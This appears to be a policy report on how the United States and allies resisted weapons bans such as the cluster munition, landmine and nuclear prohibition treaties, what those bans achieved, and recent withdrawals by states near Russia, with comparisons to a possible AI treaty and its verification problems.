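| Shape the treaty through allies | Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Embarrassment when cables leaked | Partial success |
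| Press allies to stay out | US paper to NATO members, October 2016 | Strain on allied governments | No NATO member has joined the TPNW |
| Press members to leave | US letter on the TPNW, October 2020 | Publicity for the treaty | Failed |
| Deny that the treaty creates wider law | US, British and French statement, July 2017 | Small, but the objection needs repeating | Effective so far |
| Launch a parallel initiative | US programme on the "environment" for disarmament, from 2018 | Expectations of progress | An alternative for allies, but no reductions |

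### Talks that never have to end

The easiest method is to prolong the talks. A government can attend every session of a consensus forum and accept more expert discussion without ever agreeing to a treaty. In May 2009, British officials worried that states would lose interest in the CCW's slow talks on cluster munitions, according to a leaked U.S. State Department cable, *U.S.-UK Cluster Munitions Dialogue* (2009). Their American counterparts replied that many governments did not want to be blamed if the talks collapsed and would let them continue without progress.

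Delaying a treaty works best when its supporters think they need the state that is blocking it. According to Erickson, the United States defeated international controls on legal small-arms sales in 2001 and 2006, and supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty then waited for American agreement before opening formal talks. The landmine and cluster munition coalitions were willing to go ahead without the great powers, so a veto in Geneva only delayed them.

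Carpenter argues in World Politics Review that failed talks push other governments to act and stigmatise the states that blocked agreement. In early 2022 she expected governments to take up the issue of autonomous weapons again within five years, outside Geneva. The main talks were still in Geneva in November 2026, so supporters can tolerate deadlock for a long time.

### A weaker treaty to compete with the ban

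After most of its allies signed the cluster munition ban in 2008, the United States kept working for a less restrictive protocol under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The 2011 draft would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. It would have let states keep newer ones that met certain technical standards and take up to twelve years to phase out the rest.

The case for the protocol was that it might bind the United States, Russia and China, which had very large stocks of cluster munitions and were not going to join the ban. The protocol would have required the United States to give up many of its older weapons. But the ban's supporters thought it would give legal approval to weapons they had just outlawed. The British, who supported a protocol in principle, told the Americans in 2009 that they had come to see the CCW talks as "CCM minus", a reduced version of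 the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

In November 2011 about fifty states opposed the draft, and the CCW's review conference ended without a protocol. The consensus rule, which had protected the users of cluster munitions in 2006, now let the ban's supporters block the weaker text. They kept their standard intact but left the holdouts' old stocks without new limits.

### Article 21 and the American reading of it

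The United States did not attend the conferences that produced the cluster munition ban, but it lobbied governments that did. Its main concern was interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces to fight together. The draft forbade members to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to use the weapons, so an allied officer might break the treaty by helping American pilots who carried them. The Monitor's *Interoperability and the Prohibition on Assistance* (2011) counts 57 leaked US cables about the negotiations, from 24 locations.

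The result was Article 21, whose third paragraph lets members take part in military operations with non-members that might use cluster munitions. Under the fourth paragraph, a member still may not use, stockpile or transfer the weapons itself, or expressly request their use when it has exclusive control over the choice of munition. If a British officer asks for an air strike and an American commander chooses cluster bombs, the officer has not clearly crossed any of those limits, even though the request led to the attack.

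Campaigners answer that the article also requires members to discourage the use of cluster munitions, so it can hardly permit members to help others use them. Human Rights Watch's *Interoperability and the Prohibition on Assistance* (2008) urged the Dublin delegates to protect the ban on assistance as an essential part of a modern weapons treaty.

The United States continued to press its own interpretation after the text was final. It tried and failed to stop Afghanistan from signing, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition (2010). In late December 2008 American diplomats told the Afghan government that Article 21 allowed the United States to move cluster munitions through a member's territory, and even to store and use them there.

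The 2009 cable shows how this worked with a close ally. Britain wanted American cluster munitions off its territory by 2013, including from Diego Garcia, an Indian Ocean island with a large American base. But British officials confirmed that ships offshore could still hold the weapons, and most of the Diego Garcia stock was already on ships. They also proposed temporary exceptions for particular operations. Nicolas Pickard, who led the British side, suggested waiting to settle these until Parliament had dealt with the treaty, so that ministers could tell members about the removal request without "complicating/muddying the debate".

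WikiLeaks published the cable in 2010, and the plan became a public embarrassment. In January 2011 a minister told the House of Lords that the government had arranged no temporary exceptions, although British law allows them, and that the United States had already cleared its stocks from all British territories (Hansard, *Cluster Munitions (Prohibitions) Act 2010*, 2011). The removal probably did little to limit the American forces, which had described these munitions as "exceeding operational planning requirements", according to The Monitor's *United Kingdom*.

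Other members have not generally accepted the American reading. By 2011 at least 17 members and signatories had agreed with the campaigners that Article 21 does not permit deliberate assistance. Eight had given ambiguous answers, and Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom disagreed. Earl Turcotte, who had led Canada's negotiating team, resigned over his government's plans for applying the article. Hansard's *Cluster Munitions Convention* shows that members of the House of Lords were still questioning the British interpretation in June 2025.

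The United States therefore got most of what it wanted from the allies it fights beside most often, and much less from the others. The clause also made it easier for those allies to join, so it may have brought the treaty more members while weakening its rule on joint operations.

### Telling allies to stay out

On 17 October 2016, ten days before a UN committee voted on whether to start talks on a nuclear ban, the US mission to NATO sent allies and partners an unsigned diplomatic paper. It urged them to vote against the talks, "not to merely abstain" (Reif, 2016, *UN Approves Start of Nuclear Ban Talks*). The United States also asked its allies not to take part if negotiations began anyway, according to ICAN's *US pressured NATO states to vote no to a ban* (2016).

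All of NATO's members voted no except the Netherlands, which abstained after its parliament had pressed the government to support the talks. No NATO member has joined the treaty.

Many allies had been moving away from the ban before the American paper arrived, so the paper was less successful than it looks. Dall (2017), in *A Balancing Act*, notes that 19 of NATO's 25 non-nuclear members had attended all three conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons. Many lost interest once the discussion turned from those effects to a ban. At the second conference, in February 2014, Germany had already warned that comparisons with landmines were unconvincing and might antagonise states whose cooperation disarmament needed. The American paper probably did more to prevent abstentions than to change anyone's basic view.

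It also put allied governments in a difficult position at home. Norway voted no but said publicly that it sympathised with the ban's supporters, and that disarmament had been too slow because the nuclear powers had not engaged wholeheartedly. Dall argued that the nuclear powers owed serious progress on disarmament to the allies they had asked to oppose the ban.

The leak also helped the campaign. American diplomats had warned that a ban "could impact non-parties as well as parties", according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on Arms Control Law's *U.S. Pressured NATO States to Vote No to the Ban Treaty* (2016). ICAN took the leaked paper as proof that a ban would matter even without the nuclear-armed states. The American position was consistent, since a treaty that removes no warheads can still stop an ally from hosting them, but it undermined the public claim that the ban was merely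 symbolic.

Countries outside NATO also hesitated. In July 2017 Dall expected Sweden and Switzerland to join the TPNW soon, but neither had by the time it took effect in 2021. A Swiss government report argued that the country's security was tied to that of its NATO neighbours. Hill (2021), in *NATO and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, points out that NATO's activities with partners have no nuclear element, and suggests that some partners feared joining would make NATO warier of them. If so, NATO influenced them without needing to make threats.

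### Asking members to leave

In October 2020, when the TPNW had 47 of the 50 ratifications it needed, the United States wrote to states that had ratified it, telling them they had "made a strategic error and should withdraw". It claimed that the five original nuclear powers and its NATO allies were united against the treaty's possible repercussions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. urges countries to withdraw from U.N. treaty banning nuclear weapons* (2020). The treaty reached 50 ratifications three days after that report.

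The request came too late, because a government that has already ratified would have to reverse itself in public and explain why, while one that is still deciding can stay out quietly. The treaty also obliges members to encourage others to join, so the United States was asking them to do nearly the opposite of what they had promised. Beatrice Fihn, then ICAN's director, argued that the letter showed the nuclear powers were panicking.

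### Objecting to a treaty that does not bind

On 7 July 2017, the day governments adopted the TPNW, the United States, the United Kingdom and France said there would be "no change in the legal obligations on our countries", NDTV reported. That September NATO's members jointly rejected any argument that the treaty "reflects or in any way contributes to the development of customary international law", and they repeated this in December 2020. Hill, a former NATO legal adviser, says it was rare and perhaps unprecedented for NATO's governing council to comment on a treaty that was not yet in force.

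States make such statements because a treaty can influence customary law, which may bind countries that never joined it. If more and more states joined the TPNW and said that the law already forbade nuclear weapons, a court might one day agree with them.

An objecting state has two defences. It can argue that no rule has formed, because the practice must include the states most affected, here those with nuclear weapons and their allies. If a rule does form, the state can rely on the persistent objector rule, which exempts a state that objected openly while the new rule was forming and has maintained its objection. The exemption does not cover a government that stays silent for thirty years and objects only when a case reaches court.

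Joint statements are therefore a kind of legal insurance, and Hill judges that they appear to be working. They are easy to issue, but governments need to repeat them, and each repetition draws attention to the treaty. An objection also does not protect a state from a peremptory norm, which the TPNW's members say they want to build. But such a norm requires acceptance by the international community as a whole, which is very hard to show while the nuclear powers and dozens of allies object. The statements also do nothing to stop stigma, which does not depend on courts.

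### An alternative to the ban

Within days of the TPNW's adoption, Christopher Ford of the US National Security Council said that the United States would seek to "ease tension and strengthen trust between states" (Sanders-Zakre, 2017, *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted*). In 2018 this idea became an American programme, later named Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament. More than 40 countries attended its first full meeting in Washington in July 2019 and discussed what leads states to keep nuclear weapons and how to change those conditions.

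The programme let allies work on disarmament without supporting the ban, and it met part of Dall's demand for something in return. But it has produced no reductions and did not stop the TPNW from taking effect. A state that says disarmament must wait for better conditions also invites questions about what it is doing to improve them. Hill warns that repeating commitments without acting on them can look like a veiled attempt to preserve the status quo.

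### The objectors' own case

The objecting states are protecting security guarantees as well as weapons. The United States has promised to protect many governments that rely on its nuclear arsenal for their defence. Ford (2017), in *Responding to the “Ban”*, argued that a treaty delegitimising those promises could make aggression more likely. Such a treaty might also discourage companies in member states from dealing with firms involved in nuclear defence.

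Supporters reply that a country can join the ban and stay in NATO, whose founding treaty does not mention nuclear weapons. A group of Norwegian legal scholars concluded in 2018 that Norway could do so if it distanced itself from alliance documents endorsing the possible use of the weapons. Hill accepts that this might be legal, but he expects other allies to respond with severe political consequences. The objectors have the better argument here, because an alliance depends on what its members expect of one another as well as on its treaty text.

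Ford pointed out that the basic inspections the TPNW requires had failed to expose Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991. This is a serious weakness if the treaty is meant to eliminate nuclear weapons, but it matters much less if the treaty is meant mainly to stigmatise them, because most of its members have never tried to build any.

The broadest objection is that rules made without the main military powers weaken the law. If powerful states openly ignore a growing number of treaties, other governments may take treaties in general less seriously. John Bravaco, an American diplomat, said in 2017 that a ban on nuclear weapons would come "at enormous cost to the NPT political process" without eliminating one warhead, according to Exchange Monitor's *U.S.: Nuke Ban Could Undermine NPT*. Austria's ambassador, Thomas Hajnoczi, answered that no comparable treaty had started with every state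 taking part. The American objection is stronger where a new treaty competes with one that the great powers already obey than where they have blocked any agreement.

### What an AI-leading state could withhold

Countries that produced landmines could put little pressure on members of the ban by withholding mines, because mines were cheap and many countries made them. The United States could put much more pressure on members of an AI treaty, because many countries depend on American companies for advanced chips, cloud computing and the most capable AI models.

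Chip exports are the clearest example. An American export rule of January 2025, since withdrawn, would have given 18 allies and partners nearly unrestricted access to advanced AI chips and limited exports to most other countries. Its main purpose was to keep the chips from China, but a future American government could sort countries by whether they had joined an AI treaty and reward those that stayed out with larger quotas or new data centres.

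A supplier can withdraw cloud services much faster than weapons or chips that a customer already has. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, another treaty body it has not joined. In May the Associated Press reported that the prosecutor had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. A treaty secretariat or a national AI regulator that ran on American cloud services would be vulnerable to similar pressure.

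A leading state could also delay the release of new models in member countries, or refuse to let those countries' experts test them. Refusing tests would be especially damaging, because a coalition that cannot examine the most capable systems will struggle to show that they are dangerous.

If these methods were used, companies would lose sales, and customers would look for suppliers that could not cut them off. In October 2025, for instance, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the International Criminal Court planned to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package. Models whose trained parameters are public are even harder to withhold. Chinese companies have released many of the best such models, so a country that lost access to American models could turn to Chinese ones, though these are some months behind the American ones.

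## What treaties without the great powers have changed

The great powers could not stop the three bans from taking effect, but a treaty in force may still change very little. A ban can affect its members, non-members, victims, and the wider norm (what governments in general treat as acceptable), and it can succeed in one of these areas while failing in another. In every case, it is hard to work out what would have happened without the treaty.

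### What members gave up

The best evidence that a treaty changed its members' behavior would be governments giving up weapons they had wanted to keep, while similar governments outside the treaty kept theirs. Good compliance alone is weak evidence. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often keep their promises because they promised only what they would have done anyway.

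By late 2025, 94 members of the Mine Ban Treaty had finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million antipersonnel mines in all, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the yearly report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that 42 members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions have destroyed 1.49 million weapons containing 179 million submunitions. No member of that convention has declared any stocks still to be destroyed.

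Armies would have scrapped some of these weapons anyway, because old explosives are expensive to store and become unsafe. But the United States kept many of its old cluster shells and began sending them to Ukraine in 2023. Germany and the United Kingdom also armed Ukraine, but they had already destroyed their cluster shells. The treaty therefore limited what they could do in a war they had not foreseen when they signed it.

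Members have also stopped using cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any member since governments adopted the ban in 2008. The mine ban's compliance record is worse. Greece missed its 2008 deadline for destroying its stockpiled mines and still has some. Landmine Monitor found increasing signs that Ukraine, a member, was using antipersonnel mines. Thailand accused Cambodia, another member, of laying them along their border, but Cambodia denied it.

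The Monitor still lists twelve countries as producers of antipersonnel mines, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be active. UN News (2025) counted 18 countries that had stopped making cluster munitions, and all except Argentina are members of the treaty banning them. Membership closely matches the end of production, although a government that has decided to stop making a weapon also finds it easier to join a ban.

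Production of cluster munitions seems to be growing outside the treaty. Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) found evidence of new production in four countries: Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and South Korea. The next edition found such evidence in nine, including China, India, Israel, Poland and Russia, according to Mines Action Canada. Some of the increase may come from better information, but Israel clearly restarted production. It had announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped, and it now produces cluster munitions under a three-year contract with the US Department of Defense.

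The trade in cluster munitions once involved at least 15 exporting countries and 60 recipients. Since the treaty banning them took effect in 2010, Handicap International knows of no member that has transferred them, except for purposes the treaty permits. A US plan to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye may test that record. Under the plan, which the State Department described to Congress in August 2026, the weapons would go through private companies in Türkiye, Bulgaria and the United States. Bulgaria is a member, and the treaty forbids members to assist in transfers.

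### Why casualties follow wars

If the bans protect people, casualties should fall in member countries relative to non-members with similar wars and contamination. World totals cannot show this, though campaigners and critics both quote them. The figures below are the ones the two monitors first published for each year, and the larger total includes the cluster munition casualties.

| Year | Killed or injured by mines and explosive remnants | Killed or injured by cluster munitions |
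|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7,073 | 360 |
| 2021 | 5,544 | 149 |
| 2022 | 4,710 | 1,172 |
| 2023 | 5,757 | 219 |
| 2024 | 6,279 | 314 |
| 2025 | 6,929 | 1,063 |

The Monitor recorded about 25 casualties a day in 1999, when the mine ban took effect, and about nine a day in 2013. The end of wars in Angola and Sri Lanka during those years may also have contributed to the fall, which supporters often credit to the treaty. The number rose again as fighting spread in Syria, Yemen and Afghanistan.

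The 2025 casualty figure is the highest since 2020. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports at least 1,955 people killed and 4,930 injured, with the outcome unknown for the rest. Half of the casualties were in two countries that never joined the treaty. In Myanmar, casualties rose from 545 in 2022 to 1,003 in 2023 and 2,029 in 2024 as the civil war spread, according to BNI's *Myanmar records world’s highest landmine casualties as conflict intensifies, says Landmine Monitor*. The country had 1,891 casualties in 2025.

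Casualties can also rise when a war ends. In Syria, they increased by more than half in 2025, to 1,602, because civilians were returning to mined land after the fall of the Assad government (ABC News, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, 2026).

Cluster munition casualties are even more concentrated in a single war. There were 1,063 in 2025, the third-highest annual total since records began in 2010, and 927 of them were in Ukraine, according to B.T.'s *Flere end 1000 er blevet dræbt eller såret af klyngebomber i 2025* (2026). Attacks caused 946 of the casualties and unexploded remnants caused 117. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has joined the ban on cluster munitions.

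The larger total also includes people hurt by devices that the mine ban does not cover, such as unexploded shells. In 2024 improvised mines caused 2,077 casualties and factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540. The treaty covers improvised mines that a victim sets off, but armed groups, which cannot join, make most of them. Casualties from factory-made mines are a better measure of how governments behave, and they tripled between 2020 and 2024.

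Supporters can still argue that more armies would have laid mines without the treaty. This is plausible, because dozens of countries that once had mines fought wars or faced rebellions after 1999 with none left in their stockpiles. But nobody has a good estimate of how many injuries that prevented.

### Cleared land and what it is worth

Land clearance is easier to connect to the treaty, which sets deadlines for it and provides for help from richer members. In 2025 deminers cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,453 antipersonnel mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). Treaty members accounted for 95% of that land, and three of them, Cambodia, Croatia and Iraq, for 81%. Croatia has declared itself free of known mines. Members also released 114 square kilometres of land contaminated by cluster munitions in 2025, 15% more than the year before.

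Members have made poor progress against their deadlines, however. In 2014 they set a goal of finishing mine clearance by 2025, but only five had finished since then. Of the 32 that still had deadlines in 2025, 26 had been working for 20 years or more. Part of the problem is that donors choose which countries to fund. In 2024, Ukraine received a third of international funding, while Chad and Niger received little or nothing.

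In *Landmines and Spatial Development*, Giorgio Chiovelli, Stelios Michalopoulos and Elias Papaioannou measured the economic effects of landmine clearance in Mozambique. The country was heavily mined when its civil war ended in 1992 and was declared mine-free in 2015. The economists collected thousands of reports from demining organisations to establish when each place was cleared. They then used satellite images of lights at night to measure local economic activity, and compared how the lights changed in places cleared earlier and later.

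Clearing remote rural areas had little visible effect, but clearing roads, railways and trading centres had a large one. It also helped places that had never been mined, because they could now reach markets. Adding up these effects, the economists estimated that Mozambique's output in 2015 would have been about a fifth to a quarter lower without clearance. They also found that the gains would have been larger if someone had coordinated the work and cleared the main transport routes first.

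The study's design has two weaknesses. Deminers may have gone first to places that were about to grow anyway, although that would not easily explain the gains in places that were never mined. Night lights are also a rough measure of income in villages with little electricity. Moreover, the study measures the effect of clearance, not the effect of the treaty. Clearance in Mozambique began years before the Mine Ban Treaty existed, and the United States, which never joined, has been one of the largest donors to mine clearance worldwide.

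Help for survivors has received much less money than clearance. It got $36.4 million in 2024, which was 5% of international funding for mine action and 23% less than the year before. Mines Action Canada reports that the main multi-year project to help victims in Laos closed after the United States cut its foreign aid in 2025. Laos belongs to the cluster munition ban, but this help for its survivors depended on money from the United States, which does not.

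### American conduct outside the bans

If a non-member changed its policy after a treaty, at some sacrifice to itself, and its officials cited the treaty when explaining the change, that would be evidence that the treaty influenced it. The United States is the best case to examine because its decisions are well documented, and some suggest that treaties influenced it while others suggest they did not.

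| Date | American decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Stops exporting antipersonnel mines | Towards a ban, five years before the treaty |
| 1998 | Aims to join the Mine Ban Treaty by 2006 if it finds substitutes | Towards |
| 2004 | Drops that aim, but decides to give up mines that do not self-destruct | Mixed |
| 2008 | Decides to stop using cluster munitions with failure rates above 1% by the end of 2018 | Towards |
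| 2014 | Limits antipersonnel mines to the defence of Korea | Towards |
| 2017 | Drops the 2018 deadline for cluster munitions | Away |
| 2020 | Lets commanders use self-destructing mines anywhere | Away |
| 2022 | Restores the limit to Korea | Towards |
| 2023–2024 | Sends Ukraine cluster munitions and then antipersonnel mines | Away |
| 2025 | Orders an end to the limit to Korea; votes against the UN resolution supporting the cluster munition ban | Away |

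For about three decades, the United States behaved almost like a party to the Mine Ban Treaty. It last used antipersonnel mines on a large scale in the 1991 Gulf War, and it used a single munition in the war in Afghanistan. It has not produced antipersonnel mines since 1997.

Adam Bower, a political scientist at the University of St Andrews, draws on this record in *Norms without the Great Powers* (2017) to argue that a treaty can influence powerful states that reject it. The treaty gives governments and NGOs a clear rule, which they publicly apply to all states, including non-members. A non-member that breaks the rule has to justify itself, often by claiming that its case is an exception, which concedes that the rule exists. Over time, officials find it easier to stay close to the rule than to keep explaining why they broke it.

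The American landmine policy of 2014 fits this argument well. The Obama administration said it was bringing its practice outside Korea into line with the main requirements of the Mine Ban Treaty. The 2008 decision on cluster munitions also came within weeks of the negotiations in Dublin. Bower finds the influence less consistent for the International Criminal Court, which the United States, Russia and China have also not joined.

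Sceptics reply that the restraint was a coincidence, since the export ban of 1992 came before the treaty and cannot be its result. They also argue that restraint required little military sacrifice. From 2001 the United States fought insurgents whom it could usually attack from the air, and it had little need for minefields. To tell the two explanations apart, one would want to see what happened when restraint became a serious military disadvantage.

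The war in Ukraine provided that test, and the sceptics' prediction held up better than Bower's. Between July 2023 and October 2024 the United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*. It then announced two transfers of antipersonnel mines, in November and December 2024, although Ukraine belongs to the treaty that bans them.

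The stigma still seems to have affected how the Biden administration acted. It waited more than a year before sending Ukraine cluster munitions and almost three years before sending mines. President Joe Biden called the first transfer "a very difficult decision" and justified it by a shortage of ordinary shells. Officials stressed that the mines would stop working when their batteries ran out, and that Ukraine had promised not to lay them in populated areas. A government that felt no pressure would not have needed these assurances. But the pressure only delayed the transfers and added conditions.

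In December 2025 The Washington Post reported that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary in the next administration, had ordered an end to Biden's limits on where American forces could use mines. Mines Action Canada points to evidence that the United States also intends to make cluster munitions again. American mine policy has moved towards the treaty under Democratic presidents and mostly away from it under Republicans. If that pattern holds, the treaty's influence on the United States will depend heavily on which party governs.

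### Beyond one country

If a wider norm existed, governments would criticise anyone who used the weapons, including allies, and users would face some penalty. In December 2025, 138 states supported the yearly UN resolution on the cluster munition ban, including 25 that have not joined the ban. Only Russia and the United States voted against. But a vote requires little of a government, and when the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine, allies such as Britain, Canada and Spain repeated their opposition to the weapon but did not penalise the United States.

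Most countries that kept cluster munitions have not used them, which is encouraging, although many of these countries were not at war. UN News counted ten users in the first 15 years of the treaty, all of them non-members. Recent users have been fairly open about it. Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons for years, Thailand's military appeared to admit using them in its border conflict with Cambodia, and Iran fired them repeatedly at Israel in 2026. The norm against mines looks stronger, since Cambodia denied an accusation of using them.

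For the nuclear ban, the effects on states outside the treaty matter most. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that the world had 14,935 nuclear warheads at the start of 2017 and 12,241 at the start of 2025. Nearly all of the decline came from the United States and Russia dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available for military use stayed at roughly 9,500, and China's stock grew from about 270 to about 600.

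ICAN estimated that the nine nuclear-armed states spent $73 billion on their arsenals in 2019 and $100 billion in 2024. US inflation accounts for about two thirds of that increase, and the rest is a real rise in spending. There is no sign in these figures that the treaty has slowed spending. It may still have had some effect, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's build-up would have pushed spending up anyway. Better evidence of an effect would be a government cancelling a weapon, or an ally refusing to host one, and citing the treaty as a reason.

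The treaty may first have to change public opinion. Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog ran survey experiments that asked people whether their country should join, after showing some of them arguments against it. When they had seen no such arguments, about 75% of 1,333 respondents in Japan and about 65% of 1,219 in the United States supported joining. Arguments similar to those governments use against the treaty reduced support.

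Majority support in two countries that rely on nuclear weapons helps the campaign. But most people rarely think about the treaty, so their survey answers may not reflect strong opinions, and the experiments suggest that a government can weaken support by arguing against the treaty. Neither government has moved towards joining. The theory that stigma will influence nuclear-armed states through their voters depends on people caring enough to change how they vote, which these surveys did not measure.

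### Agreements that nobody checks

The mine and cluster munition bans have changed their members' behaviour with very little inspection. Limited inspection is common in arms control. In a study at Uppsala University, Wan and colleagues sorted 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 by how governments check compliance, and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. The table lists the study's four levels of oversight. The weapons examples and AI equivalents are this report's own illustrations.

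| Level of oversight | How it works | Example from weapons treaties | Equivalent for a limit on training AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | An independent body has the right to inspect | Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspectors check what a data centre is computing |
| Demonstrated | States report on themselves | Landmine and cluster munition bans | Governments report the training runs in their countries |
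| Consultation | States can raise concerns, but nothing must follow | Biological Weapons Convention | One government asks another about a suspicious project |
| None | States only promise | Protocol on blinding lasers | A public pledge not to train certain systems |

The 1990s produced 17 agreements with independent verification, and the 2000s produced none. Wan and colleagues conclude that inspection depends on rivals having some trust in each other and a lot to lose from undetected cheating. Their data cover how agreements were designed, not how well they worked. The treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles had intrusive inspections and still collapsed in 2019, so inspection does not guarantee that a treaty will last.

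Weak oversight is tolerable for mines and cluster munitions because the weapons leave evidence. Only about half the members of the cluster munition ban regularly submit yearly reports. But anyone who uses the weapon leaves fragments, unexploded submunitions and wounded people, and investigators can often identify the model and the country that made it. NGOs can therefore monitor the bans without inspectors.

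AI leaves much less for outsiders to find. Two drones may look identical even though only one needs a human to approve each attack, because the difference is in the software. The owner could switch a drone between modes with an update, and a wrecked drone might not show which mode it was in.

The largest data centres for frontier AI use as much electricity as a city and show up clearly on satellite images. But outsiders cannot tell whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a prohibited model, and a finished model is a file that someone can copy and hide. The Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent, because laboratories also use the same equipment for permitted and forbidden work. Talks on an inspection system for the convention collapsed in 2001, after the United States rejected the draft.

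Governments would also want inspectors for AI far more than they did for mines, because a secret lead in advanced AI might shift the balance of power. Most of the largest data centres are in the United States and China, so a coalition of other countries could inspect them only if those two governments agreed.

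## Withdrawal from the bans when threats rise

Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, and by the end of February 2026 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had left the Mine Ban Treaty. All five border Russia. When the first exit took effect, the ICRC said that no state had ever renounced a global humanitarian treaty before.

### Six months' notice, unless there is a war

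A state leaving the Mine Ban Treaty must give six months' notice and explain its reasons in full. If it is at war when the notice period ends, it stays bound until the war ends. The cluster munition ban has the same rule, which covers any armed conflict, including one against insurgents at home, according to Lex International's *Lithuanias withdrawal from the CCM* (2024).

The wartime rule exists because members are most tempted to use a banned weapon when they are fighting. Without it, a state under attack could leave the ban in six months. But the rule also gives members who fear a war a reason to leave before it starts. In *Legality and Reality*, a brief for an Estonian defence think tank, Delval and Rogers (2026) argue that Ukraine's inability to leave helps explain why its neighbours withdrew in 2025, while they lawfully could.

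### Ukraine's claim to have suspended the treaty

Ukraine could not leave during the war, so in July 2025 it claimed to suspend the treaty, which has no suspension clause. Its foreign ministry argued that the circumstances of the war did not exist and could not have been foreseen when the country joined in 2005. This argument resembles a doctrine in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a state may leave or suspend a treaty if a fundamental, unforeseen change in circumstances has radically transformed its obligations.

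Delval and Rogers find the argument hard to sustain, because the whole purpose of the treaty is to restrain armies in war. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use the mines, and the exit clause shows that the drafters had considered members at war. Russia was also already outside the treaty when Ukraine ratified it. Ukraine has a stronger point about fairness. Global Rift reports that, according to Ukraine's foreign ministry, Russia's mass use of mines since 2022 has given the aggressor an asymmetric advantage. But that makes Ukraine's obligation harder to keep without changing it.

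The other members rejected Ukraine's suspension of the treaty in December 2025, at a meeting Ukraine did not attend, and asked it to keep engaging with them. A member could try to sue Ukraine, but would first have to show that the treaty lets unharmed states bring a case. Few governments are likely to want to sue a country under invasion, even one that has been using the mines.

### Who left, and what they have done since

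| State | Treaty | Notice given | Exit took effect | Plans since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Convention on Cluster Munitions | September 2024 | 6 March 2025 | Intends to acquire cluster munitions |
| Estonia | Mine Ban Treaty | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Would lay mines on its border only if fighting started |
| Latvia | Mine Ban Treaty | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Same as Estonia |
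| Lithuania | Mine Ban Treaty | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Same as Estonia; also plans to make mines |
| Finland | Mine Ban Treaty | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Wants a million mines, with production from 2028 |
| Poland | Mine Ban Treaty | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Plans to make mines and may add them to its border defences |

Lithuania's parliament voted 103 to 1 in July 2024 to leave the cluster munition ban, according to Via Baltica's *Cluster Munition Coalition*. The president's office had argued that the ban limited the country's defences and weakened deterrence (Via Baltica's *Lithuania*). The defence minister, Laurynas Kasčiūnas, told parliament that Lithuania could not buy cluster munitions, train with them or allow their transfer to allies outside the treaty. Ukrinform's *Lithuania pulls from convention banning cluster munitions* also quotes him as saying modern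 versions were much safer. The treaty's other members asked Lithuania to reconsider, without success.

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine ban, and Finland's prime minister followed in April. Latvia's parliament was the first to vote to leave, according to Counter-IED Report's *Campaigners sound alarm as European nations move to exit landmine ban*. All five governments cited the threat from Russia. They also promised to keep obeying the general laws of war, which bind them in any case. By acting together, they shared the kind of criticism that Lithuania had faced alone over cluster munitions.

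Finland has published the most detailed plans. Its army began preparing to buy mines as soon as the exit took effect, and in October 2026 it said it wanted to buy a million from domestic makers for about €100 million. Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026) reports that about half a dozen Finnish companies could make them, but the army was still gauging their interest and had signed no contracts. The budget is about €100 per mine, whereas campaigners in the 1990s spoke of simple mines that cost three dollars.

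Lithuania planned to start producing mines in early 2026 in cooperation with Finland, according to Brussels Signal (2025), although Finland's own production is not due to begin until 2028. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Poland and Finland plan to make millions of mines.

The mines are part of larger border defences. Since 2024 the Baltic states have been building a fortified belt along their borders with Russia and Belarus, up to 50 kilometres deep in places, and the first bunkers and anti-tank barriers are already there. Under the current concept, the armies would lay antipersonnel mines in the belt only once hostilities began. Delval and Rogers describe Poland's East Shield programme as similar. ABC News's list of governments that recently used the mines, taken from the 2026 Landmine Monitor, includes none of the five countries.

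### Did the bans restrain anyone who felt threatened?

Sceptics can read these exits as proof that the norm held only while members felt safe. On this view, governments gave up mines because they saw little need for them, the treaty only formalised that judgement, and governments left when the need returned.

The withdrawals from the mine ban came from the members with most to fear from Russia. Eight members bordered Russia at the start of 2025. Five have left, and Ukraine claims to have suspended the treaty. The other two are Norway and Belarus, which is Russia's ally. The five are a small share of the treaty's 166 members, but that share understates the effect of rising threats, because most of the other members face no threat of invasion and those already at war can't leave.

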